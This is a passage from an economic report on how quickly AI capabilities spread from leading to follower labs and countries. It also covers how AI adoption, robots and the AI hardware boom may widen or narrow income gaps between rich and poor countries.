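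Spending shows the compute shortage more clearly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Chinese companies may have bought fewer chips because of export controls, because they had less money, or both.

So far, followers have needed far less computing to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 120 times as much computing to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as DeepSeek used to train V3.2, released that December, yet the two models had almost the same score. GPT-5 scored about four points higher than V3.2 and took around 16 times as much computing to train. The estimates for the two American models are speculative, but the differences are large enough to suggest that better methods and copying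 can make up for having far fewer chips.

Copying can't make up for all of a leading country's advantages, because a copied model still needs chips to run on. Comparing models by their test scores therefore understates the lead of a country with more chips. If AI comes to do much of a country's research and office work, the number of copies the country can run may matter as much as how good each copy is.

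Private investment in AI is also much higher in the United States. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that it reached 109 billion dollars in 2024, compared with 9 billion in China. Caixin Global (2026) gives a later American figure of 286 billion, from Stanford's 2026 index. But the state pays for a larger share of AI in China. The council cites an estimate of 56 billion dollars of Chinese public spending in 2025. Adding that to China's private total for 2024 would cut the twelvefold American lead to less than twofold, though this mixes two years and leaves out American public spending.

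Even the council calls the performance gap between countries relatively small. It quotes a Microsoft report which found that only seven countries had a model among the top 200, and that the furthest behind of them, Israel, trailed the United States by 11 months.

China has advantages of its own that are hard to copy. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States and dominates the supply of critical minerals that go into Nvidia's chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A long dispute over supplies could therefore slow both countries down.

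Customers are another advantage that could compound. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback. A better model attracts more users, who provide more feedback and more revenue to buy chips. For now, though, some users are leaving the closed laboratories. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most corporate work doesn't need the most capable model, so a follower can win customers while still months behind.

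### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these lags are between models that the public can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and a rival matches it three months after its release, the real lag is six months.

Companies already hold some models back. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave a preview only to selected organisations because it was concerned that others could use the model for cyberattacks. Rivals can't distill a model without querying it, and they can't learn much from a method they don't know exists.

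This could matter more as AI takes over AI research. A company's best model might be worth more for doing research than for selling, and the company could keep it private while selling a weaker one. It would lose revenue, as British machine builders did when the law kept them from exporting, but it might accept that loss if the private model quickly led to a much better one.

### Would automated research keep secrets better?

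Kokotajlo expects automation to make secrets easier to keep, because research labs leak through employees who talk, change jobs and sometimes spy. He thinks a company could stop its AI systems from leaking far more easily than it could stop an entire industry of people, and that a leader with better AI would also be harder to hack.

Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would probably decline, but he thinks they account for only a small part of diffusion and that selling products and publishing results matter more. He expects copying to keep up with invention, partly because a copier starts with clues, such as a finished robot to take apart.

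There is some evidence that AI helps copiers work out what others have done. Software developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, which worked backwards from them to build working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. But the model could read the repaired code, whereas a company can keep its training methods entirely secret.

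Kokotajlo accepts that copying might become almost 100 times as fast if other countries had AI as good as the leader's, but he doesn't expect them to have it in time. So the two men disagree about how useful AI that is a few months old would be. At today's pace of progress it is very useful, as the popularity of the Chinese models shows. If progress became 100 times as fast, a four-month lag would cover what now takes 33 years, and Kokotajlo's view would be much more plausible.

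### How much depends on the speed of copying

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model of a leader and a follower to study how long an agreement to pause AI development could last. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying a fixed share of the gap each month. The model measures the gap as a difference on a scale of capability, not as a ratio. When the leader advances at a steady speed, the gap settles at

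resting gap = (leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) / share of the gap copied each month

Suppose the leader gains 10 points a month, while the follower gains 2 from its own research and closes 13.3% of the gap by copying. The gap settles at 60 points, or six months of the leader's progress. The table shows what happens if AI then makes the leader's progress five times as fast.

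| What else becomes five times as fast | Resting gap in points | Resting gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 | 7.2 |
| The follower's own research | 300 | 6 |
| Copying | 72 | 1.4 |
| Both | 60 | 1.2 |

This follower gains little from doing its own research faster, but copying faster removes most of the extra gap. Kokotajlo's view resembles the upper half of the table and Davidson's the lower half, so the result depends mostly on the assumption about copying.

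That conclusion depends on the follower getting four-fifths of its progress from copying. If it got four-fifths from its own research instead, a leader that became five times as fast would eventually open a gap of 1,260 points. Making the follower's research five times as fast would reduce the gap to 300 points, and making copying five times as fast would reduce it to 252, so the two changes would matter about equally.

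Gan's own calibration puts the share of copying at 81%, but nobody has measured it. Gan derived it from two judgments by the AI Futures Project: that the follower is about six months behind, and that it would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. A follower that relied on its own research would close a six-month gap in about six months. One that needs twice as long must have been relying heavily on copying, which contributes less as the gap closes. The same reasoning would put the share at 94% if the follower were four months behind and at 58% if it were eight months behind.

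Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check on the speed of copying. The frontier gains 14 points a year, and open-weight models trail it by eight points. If four-fifths of the open-weight models' progress came from copying, they would be copying about 12% of the gap each month, close to the 10.6% in Gan's calibration. But the four-fifths share is an assumption, which this calculation can't confirm.

The model also shows why chips matter even when copying is easy. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, but only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. A follower with few chips can stay close by copying but has little power to overtake, because it has nothing left to copy once it draws level.

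## AI adoption in poorer countries

Most poorer countries are not trying to build leading AI models, so AI's effect on their incomes depends mainly on how widely their businesses, farms and public services use models built elsewhere.

### Access has spread faster than use

Lower-income countries widely adopted the steam engine about 80 years after high-income countries began using it, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The delay was about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. ChatGPT spread much faster. When OpenAI launched it in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half of it.

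These figures are not strictly comparable, because the older delays run until a technology was in wide use, whereas the ChatGPT figure counts traffic to a website. By April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The gap between whole populations is wider, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online. AI therefore seems to be following the pattern that Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies, which reached poorer countries with ever shorter delays but remained little used there.

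Business use of chatbots looks more even. The World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. On average, about 20% had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States, though in the report's overview the American figure is about a quarter. The gap is larger for more demanding uses, such as automating a whole sequence of tasks.

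But the survey leaves out the businesses where most people in poor countries work. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves. None of the six developing countries surveyed is low-income. Even among the firms surveyed, those with better managers, higher productivity and a record of innovation are much more likely to use AI.

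Many places also lack the basics for using AI. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools have no regular electricity and 68% have no consistent internet connection. About 89% of ten-year-olds there cannot read and understand a simple text, so a written chatbot would be of little use to them. More than 80 countries had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026, but of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had.

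### Robots and the value of cheap labour

Some economists expect AI to widen income gaps even if every country can buy the same machines. In 2020 Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg, Siddharth Kothari, Chris Papageorgiou and Sidra Rehman modelled two economies that differ only in productivity. In their model, robots can do workers' jobs and keep improving. The richer country uses more robots from the start because its wages are higher and it has more of the other equipment that robots work with.

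The same improvement therefore helps the richer country more. If robots account for 10% of output in the rich country and 2% in the poor one, making every robot 10% more productive raises output by about 1% in the first and 0.2% in the second. Higher output then raises wages, which makes more robots worth buying. In this model a lead in output per person compounds, but the size of the economy has no effect.

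Better robots also make investment in the rich country more profitable. If savers can invest abroad, capital leaves the poor country and its output falls for a time.

In a second version of the model, robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor country exports goods that unskilled workers make, and robots make those goods cheaper everywhere. Its terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports, worsen. If it used to export 5,000 shirts to pay for a tractor and the price of shirts halves, it now has to export 10,000. In this version, the poor country's output can fall permanently.

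Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that automation could also prevent poor countries from getting richer the way several Asian countries did. Those countries used low wages to sell manufactured goods abroad, and their firms learned from the work. Suppose labour makes up 30% of the cost of a shirt in a rich country, and workers in a poor country are equally productive but earn a tenth as much. The poor country can make the shirt for 27% less. If automation cuts labour to 5% of the cost, the saving is only 4.5%, which freight and slower delivery could easily cancel out. Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI may also save raw materials, which would hurt the countries that export them, and that a few firms in rich countries may take most of the profits.

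Low wages never gave poorer countries as large an advantage as they appeared to. In the cotton mills of 1910, low output per worker cancelled most of that advantage. But Japan, South Korea and China all moved large numbers of workers from farms into export factories, and it is not obvious what would replace that step.

The clearest signs of trouble so far are in services. Call centres and similar outsourced office work employ about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. One large online freelance marketplace reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, with the largest losses in occupations that AI can easily replace. Other studies that the World Bank cites find no measurable effect on outsourcing, or suggest that it could grow as AI makes workers more productive.

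Alonso and his colleagues' conclusion depends on their model taking the original productivity gap between the two countries as given, an assumption that critics of the pessimistic view would reject. If AI itself made the poorer country more productive, by supplying skills it lacks, the gap could shrink.

### Automation that arrives ten years late

A simple calculation shows how much income a delay could cost poorer countries if AI raises growth dramatically. Suppose AI and robots take over all work in the richest countries within 15 years, raising annual growth there from 2% to 18%, and poorer countries go through the same process ten years later.

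After 25 years, the poorer countries have had only the extra growth that the frontier had received by year 15. They have missed ten years of growth at 16 extra percentage points a year. In general, if b is the extra growth at full speed and D is the delay in years, then

income with the delay / income without it = e^(−b × D)

With b at 0.16 and D at 10, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. This makes the relative gap between them and the frontier five times as large, the same increase that Pritchett found between the richest and poorest countries from 1870 to 1990.

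The table shows income in the poorer countries as a percentage of what it would be with no delay. The figures apply once the frontier has been growing at full speed for at least as long as the delay.

| Delay | Frontier growth of 5% | Frontier growth of 10% | Frontier growth of 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 94 | 85 | 73 |
| 5 years | 86 | 67 | 45 |
| 10 years | 74 | 45 | 20 |

Lower wages alone could delay adoption in poorer countries by ten years. Suppose a robot does one worker's job and costs 40,000 dollars a year. It is just worth buying where the worker costs 40,000 dollars, but where the worker costs 4,000, the robot's cost first has to fall by 90%. That takes ten years if the cost halves every three years. Expensive credit and unreliable electricity would make the delay longer. But if the cost halved every year, the delay would be only a little over three years, and income in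 the poorer countries would be about 59% of what it would be with no delay.

Growth of 18% is the most doubtful assumption. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on American business, growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and at that rate a ten-year delay would cost poorer countries about 5% of their income. The calculation also assumes that robots can do nearly all physical work. If AI replaced only office work, poorer countries could specialise in farming, building and manufacturing, and the goods they sell might become more valuable.

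The calculation may be too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that every country eventually completes the same transition. Many never completed earlier ones. Much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks electricity, well over a century after rich countries began using it. If growth reached 18% at the frontier but levelled off at 10% in poorer countries, the relative gap would double about every nine years while that difference lasted.

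The World Bank considers much smaller effects. In the most optimistic estimate it reports, AI raises potential growth in total output during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but would catch up more slowly. Over ten years at these rates, the ratio of advanced to developing countries' output would fall by about 25% without AI but only 12% with it. Since population is growing faster in developing countries, the ratio of output per person would fall by less in both cases.

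About two-thirds of the difference in AI's expected productivity benefit comes from advanced economies adopting AI more widely, and the rest from differences in the kinds of work people do. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. Countries can do more about adoption than about their mix of jobs, at least within a decade, so the growth estimate is better read as a measure of the growth lost to slow adoption than as a forecast of what must happen.

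### AI as a substitute for missing experts

The case for optimism starts with poor countries' shortage of doctors, agronomists, engineers and experienced managers. Training more can take a generation. Rich countries already have most of the experts they need, so an AI system that gives competent advice should be worth more in a poor country.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski's theory partly supports this argument. In the earlier example of ten capabilities that multiply together, the first country had 90% of each and the second had 80%. If AI raised one capability to its full level in both countries, output would rise by 11% in the first and 25% in the second, and the relative gap would shrink. But if only the first country could use the AI, because the second lacked electricity or literate workers, the relative gap would grow by 11%.

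Poor countries also don't need to pay for frontier research. The largest American AI companies expect to spend more than 750 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2026, which is more than the annual output of many countries. The World Bank (2026) said when announcing its report that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. Local developers can adapt open-weight models, and some small models run on a phone without an internet connection. People with only a basic phone can use others by voice call or text message.

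Models need to be adapted because they often work badly in places unlike those their training data came from. In Nigeria, an AI tool for doctors ordered too many laboratory tests because it had learned the habits of hospitals in richer countries. A British model for identifying likely COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Vietnam. A system that screens for eye damage caused by diabetes rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the clinics' lighting differed from that in its training images.

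Trials of adapted tools have produced some good results. In a randomised trial across 40 health facilities in Kenya, mothers who could use the PROMPTS chatbot learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children. In Ghana, pupils practised mathematics by text message with the AI tutor Rori for two half-hour sessions a week. After eight months they had gained nearly a full year of learning, at about $5 per pupil. In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers who received AI weather forecasts changed their plans to suit the season. Some raised their spending by as much as a third, and others saved up to $560.

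The most direct evidence on business income is less encouraging. Small business owners in Kenya got advice on stock, customers and marketing from an AI assistant on WhatsApp. Only businesses that were already doing well benefited, because their owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. If this is typical, AI advice adds to a manager's judgement but can't replace it, and cheap access will help capable firms in poor countries more than average ones.

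Evidence on larger effects is scarce. Only 0.2% of articles about AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. AI can also be worse than existing methods. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile-phone records to find poor households was less accurate than traditional methods of deciding who should receive cash.

None of these trials could show whether AI helps a country catch up, which would require it to raise productivity across much of the economy, and by more than it does in rich countries over the same period. The results do show that the missing skills are not always a barrier. Pupils could use Rori without a trained mathematics teacher, on basic phones with weak networks.

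### Who has gained so far

So far, the largest national gains from AI have come from selling the hardware it runs on. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (July 2026) compares first-quarter growth with the fund's April forecasts. Annualized growth beat the forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia, the four largest net exporters of AI hardware, and fell short by 0.3 points in the rest of the world. South Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5% instead of the expected 1.8%, even though it depends heavily on energy from the Middle East, which war had made more expensive.

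By October the boom had grown, and the IMF expected Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% in 2026, Vietnam's by 8.4% and Malaysia's by 5.2%, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea supplied 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware. The United States and China took more than 75% of net imports in 2025 and have built 57% of new data centres since 2024.

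Global growth has become concentrated in fewer countries. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the number of countries accounting for 95% of world growth fell from 54 in April to 32 in October. Growth in emerging and developing economies is expected to slow from 4.5% in 2025 to 3.7% in 2026, while growth in advanced economies is expected to rise from 2.0% to 2.1%.

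AI is only partly responsible. Expensive oil and gas have hurt countries that import energy, including many low-income countries that also sell nothing to the AI industry. The recent stall in convergence also began before the AI boom. India is growing quickly through domestic demand and services, without exporting chips. In July the IMF forecast 4.3% growth for sub-Saharan Africa, although the region is largely absent from the boom.

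The exporters' success is weak evidence that AI helps poorer countries catch up. Taiwan and South Korea were already rich. Thailand is poorer, but in July the IMF expected its economy to grow by only 1.9% in 2026, despite its hardware exports. The gains also come from making equipment for AI, so they provide little evidence about whether using AI makes a country's other businesses more productive. The IMF still finds only modest productivity effects in economy-wide data.

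Some of the gains could disappear quickly. The rise in AI hardware trade came from higher prices, not larger volumes. The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to slow to 4.3% in 2027. On the day of the October forecast, a sell-off of AI shares lowered South Korea's main stock index by 5.5%.

The benefit could last longer where firms learn skills they can use for other work. Developing countries, led by China, Mexico and Malaysia, supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems. Malaysia spent decades assembling and manufacturing chips for foreign companies. In 2025 the Malaysian firm SkyeChip launched the first advanced 7-nanometre chip designed in the country.
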